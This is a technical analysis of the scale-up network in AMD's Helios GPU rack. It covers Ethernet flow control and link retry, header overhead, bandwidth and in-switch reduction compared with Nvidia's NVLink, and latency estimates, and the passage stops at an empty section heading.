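Ordinary Ethernet does not guarantee delivery. When several GPUs send to the same GPU at once, frames can reach a switch faster than the output port can pass them on. Once the buffer is full, the switch discards the excess. A receiver also discards any frame with errors that FEC could not repair. Most networks can tolerate this because software at the two ends detects the loss and resends the data. A direct write to memory has no such software to resend lost data, and an unrepaired error can stop the program.

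A whole rack carries so much traffic that damaged frames are common, even though they are rare on any one lane. APNIC gives a typical error rate after FEC of one bit in 10¹⁵, or about one error every 2.8 hours on a 100 Gbit/s link. Helios can carry about 10¹⁵ bits per second from the GPUs to the switches and the same amount back. At that error rate, a fully loaded rack would have about two errors per second.

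A lossless network has to keep buffers from overflowing and recover data corrupted in transit. UALink does both in its data link layer. It prevents overflow with credits, which represent free space in the receiver's buffer. The sender uses up credits as it transmits and stops when it has none left. If a 640-byte flit arrives with a wrong checksum, the sender transmits it again.

Ethernet's older method of preventing buffer overflow is Priority Flow Control (PFC). When a buffer is nearly full, the receiver signals the sender to pause one class of traffic, but data keeps arriving until the signal takes effect. Based on APNIC's estimates of link delay, about 17 KB could arrive on a 400 Gbit/s link in that time, so the receiver has to reserve that much space for each class. According to Opsasnick's *Overview of UEC Link Layer Retry (LLR) and Credit-Based Flow Control (CBFC)*, the buffer can still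 overflow and lose frames if the pause signal is lost or the cable is longer than the engineers assumed.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which adapts Ethernet for AI and supercomputing, has added credits and link retry similar to UALink's. Each credit message contains a running total, so if one is lost, the next makes up for it. If engineers underestimate the length of a cable, the only effect is that the link runs below its full speed.

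For link retry, the sender numbers its frames. If frame 3 arrives damaged, the receiver discards frame 4 when it follows and reports frame 2 as the last good one. The sender then repeats everything from frame 3. The sender puts the frame number in the preamble, a fixed pattern that already precedes every Ethernet frame, so the number uses no extra bandwidth.

ESUN requires switches to support both credits and retry, but makes both optional for GPUs. SUE accepts either pause signals or credits. It calls for link retry where the hardware supports it, and also tracks frames end to end. If a frame still goes missing, GPU B requests it again, and GPU A resends that frame and all later ones. Native UALink has no such end-to-end recovery. Onufryk and colleagues warn that an internal switch error can affect every GPU in the network and force the application to restart. If UALoE has end-to-end recovery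 like SUE's, it could be more robust than native UALink in this respect.

AMD's statements are consistent with retry on each link. In its launch text, AMD promises that the network handles brief faults "without packet drop". If a link fails permanently, the transfer circuits switch to other links automatically, with a loss of about 3% of bandwidth. AMD's management software takes about a second to rebalance traffic that comes directly from the GPU's compute units. ESUN has no procedure for rerouting, so AMD must have developed one itself or taken it from elsewhere.

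These Ethernet additions, which protect UALoE traffic from loss, have a much shorter track record than Ethernet itself. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3* (2026), released a week before Helios launched, corrected "race conditions" (faults that occur when events happen in an unexpected order) between credits and link retry. AMD has not said whether UALoE uses the consortium's version of either mechanism, so the correction may not apply to Helios.

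### How much overhead Ethernet adds

Tom's Hardware warned in June that Ethernet might lose more bandwidth to protocol overhead than a dedicated network. The published header sizes allow a rough test of this. The comparison can leave out forward error correction (FEC) because native UALink and Ethernet lanes both offset its overhead with faster signalling.

With SUE's shortest header, a frame has 42 bytes of fixed overhead:

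- 20 bytes for the preamble and the gap between frames
- 6 bytes for the short address header
- 8 bytes for the reliability header
- 8 bytes for two checksums

Each write adds an 18-byte command. A single 256-byte write occupies 316 bytes on the link, of which 81% is useful data. An ESUN-style frame with full Ethernet addresses would have 54 bytes of fixed overhead, assuming the same reliability header and checksums. Standard Ethernet, IP and UDP headers would raise the fixed overhead to 78 bytes.

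In native UALink, the same write needs 256 bytes for the data and a 32-byte half-flit for the request and a response. (The response travels the other way, but when traffic is balanced, each direction carries as many responses as requests.) Every 640-byte flit also has 12 bytes of overhead, so data makes up 87% of the bytes sent.

| Share of useful data | Native UALink | SUE, short header | ESUN-style header | IP and UDP headers |
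|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 64-byte write | 49% | 52% | 47% | 40% |
| One 256-byte write | 87% | 81% | 78% | 73% |
| 4,096 bytes as 16 packed writes | 94% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

The first row is the least certain because it relies on APNIC's assumption that a UALink write of less than 256 bytes also needs a 32-byte mask to show which bytes to change. Without the mask, native UALink would reach 65%, higher than all three Ethernet formats.

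Packing makes the largest difference. Sixteen 256-byte writes sent in separate frames would stay at 81% with SUE's short header, but packing them into two frames raises the share to 92%. Small writes gain even more. Sixteen 64-byte writes packed into one frame would reach 76%, compared with 52% for one sent alone.

Native UALink needs compression to reach 94% useful data. Without it, each write takes its own control half-flit, so the share stays at 87% however many writes there are, lower than in any of the packed Ethernet formats. SUE's commands could also be compressed. If they shrank to 8 bytes, packed Ethernet frames would be 95% useful data, slightly more than native UALink.

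UALink does have an advantage when a GPU sends small amounts of data to many others, as in an all-to-all exchange, because a flit can hold writes for different GPUs, while all the writes in an Ethernet frame must go to the same one. Spreading traffic over many links can also leave few writes in each Ethernet frame. In the earlier example of eight GPUs generating text with Llama 3.1 405B, each step of a ring all-reduce moves about 4 KB, or 16 writes. If a GPU sent each write over a different one of its 36 links, each frame would hold only one write.

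Overhead matters least in such cases because the fixed delay takes up nearly all of the time. Large transfers do need the bandwidth, but they create queues long enough for the GPU to fill its frames.

The claim that Ethernet has more protocol overhead is therefore correct for single 256-byte writes, where Ethernet with SUE's short header carries about 7% less data than native UALink. With full IP headers, the loss would be about 16%. For large packed transfers, the loss is only 2–4%, and compression could eliminate it. Keysight cites a figure from the ESUN specification that a 20% drop in bandwidth slows training by 5% in a group of 128 accelerators. If the effect is proportional, a 7% loss would slow training by less than 2%.

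If SemiAnalysis is right about the MI455X's lane speeds, running native UALink would reduce the GPU's bandwidth by a third, and all of these losses are smaller than that.

### Is UALoE really UALink?

Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis accuse AMD of renaming Infinity Fabric, the link in its earlier eight-GPU servers. They write that AMD called the Ethernet version "IF over Ethernet" before changing the name to UALink over Ethernet, and they do not accept it as real UALink.

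AMD writes in its white paper that each UALoE link uses "two lanes and the AMD Infinity Fabric protocol". Elsewhere, the company consistently presents the network as UALink. Its driver's kernel documentation is titled "UALink Support", and it counts the GPU's connections in "stations", the UALink term for a group of four lanes. In SiliconANGLE's *Co-design networking powers AMD Helios rack-scale AI* (2026), AMD's Soni Jiandani says that the company worked closely with Meta to make UALink over Ethernet the network that joins the GPUs. None of this shows that the messages on the links follow the UALink standard.

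Infinity Fabric and UALink are closely related, however. Onufryk and colleagues, who presented the standard for the consortium, say the first specification was "seeded with the proven Infinity Fabric protocol". Chen and colleagues themselves call one recent version of AMD's link "somewhat of a superset of UALink". So a link could use Infinity Fabric and still have much in common with UALink. SemiAnalysis has since softened its wording, and its glossary now describes UALoE as running the UALink protocol over Ethernet switches.

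Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* reports that the consortium now publishes the data link and physical layers separately from a common specification for the upper layers. UALoE necessarily replaces the UALink data link layer, but AMD's name would be justified if UALoE kept the upper layers' request types, GPU identification, ordering rules and response to each write. Another company's UALink accelerator could then process the messages after removing the Ethernet headers.

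AMD has not published the message format or publicly stated that UALoE conforms to the standard, so nobody outside AMD and its partners can run this test. SemiAnalysis is right that UALoE is not native UALink and that AMD changed the name, but it has not shown that the upper layers differ.

"Tunnelled" may also be inaccurate. A network tunnel carries complete packets of one protocol inside packets of another, so the word would fit if the GPU first built UALink flits and then put them into Ethernet frames. SUE instead puts memory commands directly into the frame. AMD's mention of Infinity Fabric suggests that UALoE may do the same, so "carried over Ethernet" is safer.

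The dispute affects AMD's promise of openness but has no direct effect on the speed of Helios, where all the GPUs come from AMD. A switch maker needs to know only the outer Ethernet format, so companies can compete to supply switches even if the contents of the frames remain secret. A company that wanted to connect its own accelerator to AMD's GPUs would also need to know the format of those contents. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* notes that UALink could in principle let buyers mix accelerators from different vendors, but that nobody does so yet. Broadcom has published SUE, and the UALink Consortium offers an evaluation copy of its *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025) to anyone who accepts its terms, but AMD has released no comparable document for UALoE.

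## Bandwidth compared with NVLink: the specifications

AMD's advertised scale-up bandwidth over Ethernet is 20% higher than Nvidia's over NVLink, now that Nvidia has lowered its figures to 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack. But Nvidia's switches can add up data as it passes through them, which speeds up large all-reduces more than AMD's extra bandwidth does.

### How AMD arrives at 260 TB/s

Each MI455X has 72 lanes for the scale-up network, and each lane carries 200 Gbit/s in each direction. The rest is arithmetic:

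- 72 lanes × 200 Gbit/s = 14.4 Tbit/s per GPU, one way
- 14.4 Tbit/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.8 TB/s one way
- 1.8 TB/s × 2 directions = 3.6 TB/s two way
- 3.6 TB/s × 72 GPUs = 259.2 TB/s for the rack

AMD rounds this up to 260 TB/s. According to AMD's white paper, each switch chip has a two-way bandwidth of 21.6 TB/s, so the twelve chips together also provide 259.2 TB/s, enough to carry everything the GPUs can send.

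Counting one direction only, the rack can deliver at most about 130 TB of data per second.

Descriptions of the rack use several units for the same connections:

| Unit | Bandwidth, one way | Number per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 200 Gbit/s | 72 |
| UALoE link (two lanes) | 400 Gbit/s | 36 |
| Station (four lanes) | 800 Gbit/s | 18 |

AMD's Linux driver documentation lists 18 stations per GPU, while its white paper lists 36 links. Both come to 14.4 Tbit/s, because each station is two links. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) lists 432 connections of 200 Gbit/s per switch, while AMD lists 216 of 400 Gbit/s, which is the same total bandwidth. Links describe the wiring best, because 18 stations don't divide evenly among 12 switches. Each GPU has three links to each switch, or one and a half stations, so the two links in some stations must go to different switches.

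The previous GPU, the MI355X, had seven direct links of 153 GB/s each, counting both directions, or 1.07 TB/s in total. The MI455X has 3.4 times as much total bandwidth. Bandwidth between any two GPUs increases about 23-fold, because a GPU can now use all of its lanes to communicate with one other GPU through the switches.

### NVLink 6 before and after October 2026

Nvidia's original figures come from a similar calculation. Shan and colleagues give its NVSwitch chip a capacity of 28.8 Tbit/s in each direction, which is 400 Gbit/s for each of 72 GPUs. The rack has 36 of these chips, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. A GPU connected to all 36 therefore has 14.4 Tbit/s one way, the same as an MI455X, so the totals for both directions are again 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 259.2 TB/s per rack.

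Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* also uses the figure 28.8, but for the capacity of a whole switch tray in terabytes per second. Each tray's four chips together carry 115.2 Tbit/s, or 14.4 TB/s, in each direction. Adding both directions gives 28.8 TB/s per tray, and nine trays again total 259.2 TB/s.

In late October 2026, Nvidia lowered its bandwidth specifications for both the network and the GPU's memory. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* lists the old and new values:

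| | Nvidia, original | Nvidia, current | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth per rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |

Nvidia left computing speed and memory capacity unchanged. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Nvidia commented publicly on the reduction. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) describes the new values as final and the earlier ones as preliminary. Comparisons written before November, including StorageReview's, show equal bandwidth and are therefore out of date.

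The new totals are consistent with each other (72 × 3 TB/s = 216 TB/s), but they aren't enough to determine what Nvidia changed. Each GPU could still use all 36 of its switch connections at about 333 Gbit/s each, or use only 30 at the full 400 Gbit/s.

### Twelve large switches or 36 small ones

In both Helios and Nvidia's rack, every GPU connects to every switch chip and can reach any other GPU through just one of them. The racks differ in the size of their switch chips.

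Each Tomahawk 6 switch has enough lanes to give every GPU seven, but UALoE links use lanes in pairs, so the limit is six. Helios therefore needs twelve switches and leaves 80 lanes unused on each.

These idle lanes don't reduce the GPUs' bandwidth, because all 72 lanes of every GPU already connect to a switch. The buyer still pays for the rack's 960 idle switch lanes, nearly as many as two Tomahawk 6 chips have.

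Shan and colleagues contrast this with NVSwitch, which Nvidia designed to have no spare capacity in a 72-GPU rack. That was true of the original specification, but at 3 TB/s per GPU, Nvidia's GPUs can use only 24 of the 28.8 Tbit/s on each switch chip. Unless Nvidia has also lowered the switch's rating, about 17% of its capacity now goes unused, compared with 16% in Helios.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
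|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | 12 | 36 |
| Capacity per chip, one way | 102.4 Tbit/s | 28.8 Tbit/s |
| Capacity the GPUs can use | 86.4 Tbit/s | 24 Tbit/s |
| Bandwidth lost if one chip fails | 8% | 3% |
| Bandwidth lost if one tray fails | 17% | 11% |

Nvidia's smaller chips give it an advantage when one fails, because each carries a smaller share of the traffic. But AMD's rack has fewer switches, cables and connectors that can fail, according to StorageReview. AMD also starts with more bandwidth, so if a Helios rack lost an entire switch tray, each GPU would still have 3 TB/s, as much as Nvidia now specifies for a fully working rack.

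### Would native UALink be faster on this GPU?

Native UALink would probably not give the rack more bandwidth. At the 128 Gbit/s per lane that SemiAnalysis lists for it, a GPU could send only 1.15 TB/s, and the rack's two-way total would be 166 TB/s. That total is 36% less than with UALoE and 23% less than Nvidia's reduced figure.

AMD's documents are consistent with this list where they cover it. The only rate the white paper gives for native UALink is for the GPU's connection to its network cards, which runs at 128 Gbit/s per lane with eight lanes to each card. ServeTheHome describes the same arrangement. AMD's product page for the MI455X lists UALoE as the scale-up connection and UALink as the scale-out one. None of these documents mentions a faster native mode.

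The specifications describe how AMD uses UALink in Helios, but the chip might be capable of more. Shan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. The GPU package has two identical input/output dies with 72 lanes each. One connects to the switches and the other to the CPU and network cards, so the lanes to the switches have the same abilities as the lanes to the cards. If AMD had a 200 Gbit/s UALink mode, it could have used it for the cards too, and each card would have needed fewer lanes.

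The lanes already run at 212 Gbit/s for Ethernet, and the 200 Gbit/s version of UALink uses almost the same signals, so the electrical signalling can't be the limit. The missing part would be the logic that packs and checks UALink flits at that speed. This logic is normally built into the silicon, so AMD probably could not add it with a software update.

If 128 Gbit/s is the limit, this GPU gets at least as much bandwidth over Ethernet as it would over native UALink, even after accounting for headers. A stream of single 256-byte writes would deliver about 1.4 TB/s of useful data over UALoE with an ESUN-style header, and about 1 TB/s over native UALink, assuming that native UALink's overhead is the same at 128 Gbit/s as at 200.

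If there is a 200 Gbit/s mode that AMD hasn't disclosed, the result reverses. Both versions would then have 1.8 TB/s, and native UALink would deliver about 3% more useful data than UALoE in large transfers and 11% more in single 256-byte writes. Whether the mode exists matters for any later Helios rack with UALink switches, but it doesn't affect the comparison with NVLink, because the racks AMD's customers are buying use UALoE.

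### Adding up data inside the switch

When the GPUs do the adding in an all-reduce themselves, the data has to cross the network almost twice, once to form the sums and once to distribute them. In a ring of *N* GPUs, each GPU sends and receives this multiple of the size of its result:

2 × (*N* − 1) / *N*

For 72 GPUs, this is 2 × 71/72, or 1.97. No other arrangement requires less traffic per GPU if the switches only forward data.

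A switch that can add numbers reduces the traffic. Suppose four GPUs again hold the partial results 3, 1, 4 and 2. Each sends its number to the switch, which computes the sum, 10, and sends it back to all four. Each GPU sends its result once and receives the sum once, however many GPUs take part. With 72 GPUs, in-switch reduction therefore cuts the traffic in each direction by almost half compared with a ring, and replaces the ring's 142 successive rounds with one trip to the switch and back.

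NVLink 6 switches can do this because each has engines for SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). These engines perform reductions and multicast (copying one message to several GPUs). Tom's Hardware gives their speed as 14.4 trillion operations per second per tray for one-byte numbers.

That speed is just enough for the original network at full load. At 3.6 TB/s per GPU, a tray receives 14.4 TB per second from the GPUs, or 14.4 trillion one-byte numbers, and each number requires about one addition. At 3 TB/s per GPU, the engines have capacity to spare.

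Helios almost certainly lacks reduction in its switches. AMD's white paper covers the scale-up network's encryption, fault recovery and monitoring but doesn't mention this function. StorageReview describes the switches as ordinary Ethernet chips that forward each frame according to a fixed table of addresses. To add up the numbers in the frames, a switch would also have to parse AMD's message format and identify the number type. It would need unencrypted data too, but AMD offers encryption on every UALoE link.

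Version 2.0 of the UALink standard adds computing inside the network, according to Converge Digest, so a future native UALink switch could have the same advantage as NVSwitch.

The example of eight GPUs processing 8,192 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B shows how much this is worth. Each GPU's result is 268 MB, and without help from the switch it has to send 470 MB. At peak bandwidth, ignoring headers and fixed delays, one all-reduce would take:

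| Network | Bandwidth, one way | Data sent per GPU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios with UALoE | 1.8 TB/s | 470 MB | 0.26 ms |
| Vera Rubin, GPUs do the adding | 1.5 TB/s | 470 MB | 0.31 ms |
| Vera Rubin, switches do the adding | 1.5 TB/s | 268 MB | 0.18 ms |
| Native UALink at 128 Gbit/s, switches do the adding | 1.15 TB/s | 268 MB | 0.23 ms |

When its switches do the adding, Nvidia's rack needs about a third less time than Helios, despite having lower bandwidth. If all 72 GPUs took part, it would need about 39% less. A network without in-switch reduction would need nearly 6 TB/s per GPU to match it.

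The last row complicates the case against native UALink, because a rack with switches that perform reductions would finish large all-reduces sooner than Helios does over Ethernet, even with lanes limited to 128 Gbit/s. Such a rack remains hypothetical, since no such switch is available for Helios and AMD has not said whether the MI455X could work with one.

In-switch reduction helps much less with the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia's switches speed these up too, but they can reduce traffic on only one side of each exchange. When a token has to reach experts on eight GPUs, the sender can transmit it once and the switch can copy it, but the receiving GPUs still have to take in just as many tokens. On the way back, the switch can add up the eight results so that the original GPU receives only one, but the GPUs with the experts still have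 to send all of theirs. If bandwidth is the limit and traffic is balanced, neither step gets faster by itself, although overlapping the two could save some time.

Nvidia's advantage therefore applies mainly to tensor parallelism and to training steps that sum large amounts of data. In expert parallelism, a major reason for building 72-GPU racks, AMD should keep almost all of its bandwidth advantage.

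### Meta's smaller network

Meta is one of AMD's largest customers, but most of its orders are for a reduced version of the rack. According to Shan and colleagues, each GPU in this version has four compute dies instead of eight and six memory stacks instead of twelve. The rack has six Ethernet switches of 51.2 Tbit/s each, so its total switch capacity is a quarter of the standard Helios rack's.

If Meta's rack also has 72 GPUs, the switches can provide at most 1.07 TB/s per GPU, compared with 3.6 TB/s in the standard rack. The MI355X had about the same bandwidth as Meta's GPUs would, but only within an eight-GPU mesh, whereas Meta's GPUs could use it to reach the whole rack. Bandwidth per GPU falls by 70% while the compute silicon falls by only half, so there is less bandwidth for each unit of computing power.

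Meta chose this design for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements that people see. Shan and colleagues consider it poorly suited to large language models. They report that Meta's TBD Lab has no interest in it, and they urge AMD to persuade Meta to take the standard version. Unless Meta switches, its racks will add to the number of UALoE systems in use without showing how the full 3.6 TB/s network performs.

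### From peak to usable bandwidth

AMD has published one measurement of its scale-up bandwidth. StorageReview reports that AMD showed 3.2 TB/s at the launch and stressed that it was measured on real hardware. This is 89% of the peak, close to the 91% that an ESUN-style header would leave for data in large packed transfers. It also exceeds the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's GPU, which is 3 TB/s.

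The figure is plausible because it matches the header calculation, but it is probably a best case. AMD chose the test, and StorageReview's account doesn't give the transfer sizes or the number of GPUs. For a computing-speed result on the same slide, AMD acknowledged using the matrix shape that suited its chip best.

Peak figures also assume that traffic is spread evenly. If 71 GPUs all send to the one that hosts a popular expert, that GPU can still receive only 1.8 TB/s, so each sender gets about 25 GB/s, the bandwidth of one lane. An NVLink rack has the same problem, with about 21 GB/s per sender.

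How well a network handles such a pile-up depends on its flow control. StorageReview says UALoE uses standard Priority Flow Control. This pauses a whole class of traffic at once, so a GPU waiting for one busy destination may also have to hold back data for idle ones. AMD's transfer circuits can steer around a congested path, but this doesn't help when the congestion is at the destination.

AMD's 20% lead in scale-up bandwidth also shrinks to about 4% for the same amount of computing. An MI455X can perform about 15% more 8-bit calculations per second than a Rubin GPU, so it needs to exchange data faster to stay busy. Both GPUs read their own memory about 13 times faster than they can receive data from the rest of the rack, so software on either system has to keep most data close to the GPU that uses it.

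The bandwidth lead hardly matters for small messages. When eight GPUs generate text with Llama 3.1 405B and do the additions themselves, it saves about 6 nanoseconds of the 4 to 10 microseconds allotted to each all-reduce.

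## Latency compared with NVLink: models and switch measurements

Neither AMD nor Nvidia has published how long a message takes to travel between two GPUs in its rack. Judging by figures for individual parts, the Ethernet switches in Helios appear to add about half a microsecond each way compared with switches built for scale-up networks. For one user, that would slow text generation by about 1% at 200 tokens per second and about 6% at 1,000 tokens per second. The added delay would hardly matter in training.

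### A delay budget for one message

A message from GPU A to GPU B passes through the two GPUs' link logic, the SerDes circuits, two cables, the switch and any retimers (chips that restore a weakened signal), each of which adds latency. Error correction at the switch and at GPU B adds more.

Broadcom has published a latency budget for sending a message between two accelerators through Tomahawk Ultra, a low-latency switch chip that Helios does not use. According to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Tries To Kill InfiniBand And NVSwitch With One Ethernet Stone*, the logic in the two accelerators takes less than 150 nanoseconds (ns) in total and the switch takes 250 ns, so the message arrives in less than 400 ns. The article gives a latency of 600 to 700 ns for small packets on Tomahawk 6, the switch chip in Helios.

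| Step | Delay, one way | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sending and receiving logic | Under 150 ns in total | Broadcom's statement about its own design |
| SerDes | No separate figure | – |
| Error correction at GPU B | 13–51 ns, plus decoding | Calculation from the code length |
| Retimers | Depends on the cabling | – |
| Two cables of 2 m each | About 20 ns | Calculation from signal speed |
| Tomahawk 6 switch | 600–700 ns | Press report |
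| Whole trip in Helios | Not published | – |
| Whole trip in Vera Rubin NVL72 | Not published | – |

If the logic in AMD's GPUs is as quick as Broadcom's design, that logic and the switch together take roughly 0.75 to 0.85 microseconds each way. A GPU that reads another GPU's memory has to wait for the trip in both directions, which would take 1.5 to 1.7 microseconds. Kalyanasundharam explains that UALink's designers aimed for less than 1 microsecond from request to response in networks of one to four racks with cables shorter than 4 metres.

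Error correction adds latency because the receiver must collect a whole code word before repairing it. A 680-byte code word takes 13 ns to arrive over one of the two-lane links in Helios, and four interleaved code words take 51 ns. Each message crosses two links, so if UALoE interleaves four code words, native UALink without interleaving would be about 77 ns faster each way. Some Ethernet-based designs, including Broadcom's SUE, also allow code words half the usual length, which Xu and colleagues describe as trading some error-correcting strength for lower latency. AMD has not said which code or interleaving Helios uses.

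Broadcom's budget leaves out the time data takes to move inside the GPU. A large GPU package contains several dies, and data may have to cross much of the package to reach the right link. Using values for recent commercial hardware, *NUNA* (2026) estimates that this takes up to 0.9 microseconds when one GPU writes to another's memory, compared with 1 microsecond for the scale-up network itself. The MI455X has eight compute dies and two input/output dies, so the data's position in the package may affect latency as much as the switch does. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) examines the delay from translating memory addresses in GPU networks that use UALink, which the switch figures also omit.

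### Switch latencies

Broadcom measured Tomahawk Ultra's latency in its own laboratory. The other figures below are estimates, targets or press reports. The UALink targets come from the UALink Consortium's *A Deeper Dive* and assume 400 Gbit/s ports, the same speed as the links in Helios. The UALink specification sets no maximum latency.

| Switch chip | Capacity | Latency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
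| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tbit/s | 600–700 ns | Press report |
| Marvell Teralynx T100 | 102.4 Tbit/s | About 400 ns | Marvell's estimate |
| Native UALink, large | About 100 Tbit/s | Under 250 ns | Consortium's target |
| Native UALink, medium | About 50 Tbit/s | Under 200 ns | Consortium's target |
| Broadcom Tomahawk Ultra | 51.2 Tbit/s | Under 250 ns | Broadcom's measurement |
| Nvidia NVSwitch | 28.8 Tbit/s | Not published | – |

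The Tomahawk 6 figure matters most for Helios, but it is uncertain. In Techstrong TV's *Broadcom Tomahawk Ultra Low latency High performance and Reliable Ethernet for HPC* (2025), Broadcom product manager Robin Grindley gives the same 600 to 700 ns range for the company's "historical" Tomahawk chips, so The Next Platform may have applied the older chips' range to Tomahawk 6.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* describes Tomahawk 5 as the last Tomahawk made from a single die. Marvell argues that chips with several dies are slower because signals have to hop between them, but it sells the single-die T100 as a rival to Tomahawk 6, so it benefits from this argument. Marvell expects the T100's latency to stay below 420 ns over sustained periods.

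The figures for Tomahawk Ultra are better documented. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026) charts the shortest and longest delay on each of the switch's ports, all below 250 ns. The test used the shorter error-correcting code. *High Performance Ethernet Solutions for HPC/AI Clusters* (Kalkunte, 2025) confirms that a figure of about 250 ns includes error correction. All three presenters work for Broadcom.

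Choosing Tomahawk Ultra for its lower latency would have halved each GPU's bandwidth, because its lanes run at 100 Gbit/s, half the speed of those in Helios. But AMD would have gained a useful function, since Tomahawk Ultra can add up data for collective operations. In September 2025 Grindley said that no other Broadcom switch could do this, which supports the conclusion that the switches in Helios cannot.

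If Tomahawk 6 takes 650 ns and a UALink switch of the same size takes 250 ns, the difference is 400 ns. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages Broadcom's Tomahawk line, told The Next Platform that carrying another protocol over Ethernet adds "tens of nanoseconds", and interleaving may add more. A reasonable estimate of Helios's extra latency over native UALink is therefore half a microsecond each way. With Marvell's T100, it would be closer to a quarter of a microsecond.

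The latency penalty relative to NVLink is harder to estimate because Nvidia publishes no latency for NVSwitch. The Next Platform heard second-hand that an Nvidia engineer had given a latency of 240 ns for the company's newest InfiniBand switches, which are a different product from NVSwitch.

*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) measured a message round trip of 1.61 microseconds between two Nvidia B300 GPUs, which use the previous generation of NVLink. This was the shortest time from several test programs. It includes time spent inside both GPUs, so it is an upper limit on the round-trip latency of the links and switch. The study could not divide the total between the GPUs, the links and the switch without making assumptions.

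A round trip in Helios passes through a Tomahawk 6 switch twice, which alone would take 1.2 to 1.4 microseconds. To match the B300, the rest of the trip would have to take only 0.2 to 0.4 microseconds. Unless the switch is faster than reported, a round trip in Helios very probably takes longer than one on Nvidia's older hardware.

Tom's Hardware has put the round trip over conventional Ethernet, including the overhead of a software stack, at about 2 microseconds or more. UALoE avoids much of this overhead because the GPU package builds the frames itself. Its round trip could still be close to 2 microseconds if the switch is slow and the path inside the GPU is long.

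*Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) measured one-way transfers between Nvidia B200 GPUs, using a single group of GPU threads to find the latency and many groups to find the bandwidth. A similar latency test on Helios would settle how it compares with NVLink, but AMD has not published one.

### Small and large messages

For a single message, the earlier formula for collective operations reduces to:

*T* = *a* + *n* / *B*

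Here *a* is the fixed delay, *n* is the size of the message and *B* is the bandwidth in one direction. At 1.8 TB/s, a GPU can send 1.8 MB in 1 microsecond. If the fixed delay is also 1 microsecond, it makes up half of the total for a message of that size:

| Message size | Time to send the data | Share of total due to fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.002 microseconds | Over 99% |
| 33 KB | 0.02 microseconds | 98% |
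| 1.8 MB | 1 microsecond | 50% |
| 100 MB | 56 microseconds | 2% |

The formula also shows when AMD's higher bandwidth makes up for a slower switch. Suppose Helios has 0.5 microseconds more fixed delay than Nvidia's rack. At peak rates, 1.8 TB/s saves 0.11 microseconds per megabyte compared with Nvidia's 1.5 TB/s, so Helios would be faster for anything larger than about 4.5 MB. (This ignores headers, and it doesn't apply to all-reduces in which Nvidia's switches do the adding.)

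Mixture-of-experts models can fall on either side of that line. Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as an example, with 512 tokens on each GPU and all eight of each token's experts on other GPUs. Each GPU then sends 58.7 MB to the experts and receives about as much back. The two transfers would take 65 microseconds on Helios and 78 on Nvidia's rack, so the extra microsecond of delay for the two trips would be small compared with the 13 microseconds saved.

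With one token per GPU, each GPU sends only 115 KB, so the delay determines which rack is faster. The two racks would be equally fast at about 39 tokens per GPU. An operator serving many users at once would probably be above that number, while one that keeps batches small to answer quickly could be below it.

### The cost per token

Generating text for one user is the worst case for a slow switch. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs two collective operations in each, and every collective takes 0.5 microseconds longer. The added delay per token is:

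60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60 microseconds

At 200 tokens per second, each token takes 5 milliseconds, and the added delay is 1.2% of that time. At 1,000 tokens per second, each token takes 1 millisecond, and the delay is 6% of it. The user would then receive about 943 tokens per second instead of 1,000.

This assumes that each collective needs only one trip across the network. In a "one-shot" all-reduce, every GPU sends its whole result to all the others, and each adds up everything it receives. A "two-shot" all-reduce gives each GPU one part of the sum to compute, then distributes the finished parts in a second trip. This sends less data but incurs the delay twice. The ring described earlier needs 14 rounds with eight GPUs.

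| All-reduce on eight GPUs | Trips | Added delay per token | Share at 200 tokens/s | Share at 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 60 microseconds | 1.2% | 6% |
| Two-shot | 2 | 120 microseconds | 2.4% | 12% |
| Ring | 14 | 840 microseconds | 17% | 84% |

One-shot is the best choice for messages this small. If each GPU's result is 33 KB, as with Llama 3.1 405B, sending it to seven others takes about 0.13 microseconds at peak bandwidth.

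Software often adds far more delay than the switch. *NCCLbpf* (2026) measured about 32 microseconds for each small collective on eight B300 GPUs using NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for these operations. An extra 0.5 microseconds would add less than 2% to that. But a model that needs 120 such collectives per token would spend 3.8 milliseconds on them, which limits it to about 260 tokens per second even if its calculations take no time. A system that generates 1,000 tokens per second therefore needs much faster software, and the switch then accounts for a larger share of the delay.

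Such software exists for Nvidia's racks. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) tested all-reduces on 2 to 64 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72, an earlier Nvidia rack. It compared five existing libraries with new one-shot and two-shot programs, and the new programs were fastest for some message sizes. The difference between the switches won't be the main concern until AMD has equally well-tuned programs for Helios.

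The expert-parallelism round trip mentioned earlier takes about 17 microseconds on an NVL72 rack. If Helios matched the NVL72 in every other respect, an extra half microsecond each way would make the exchange about 6% longer.

### Work that hides the delay

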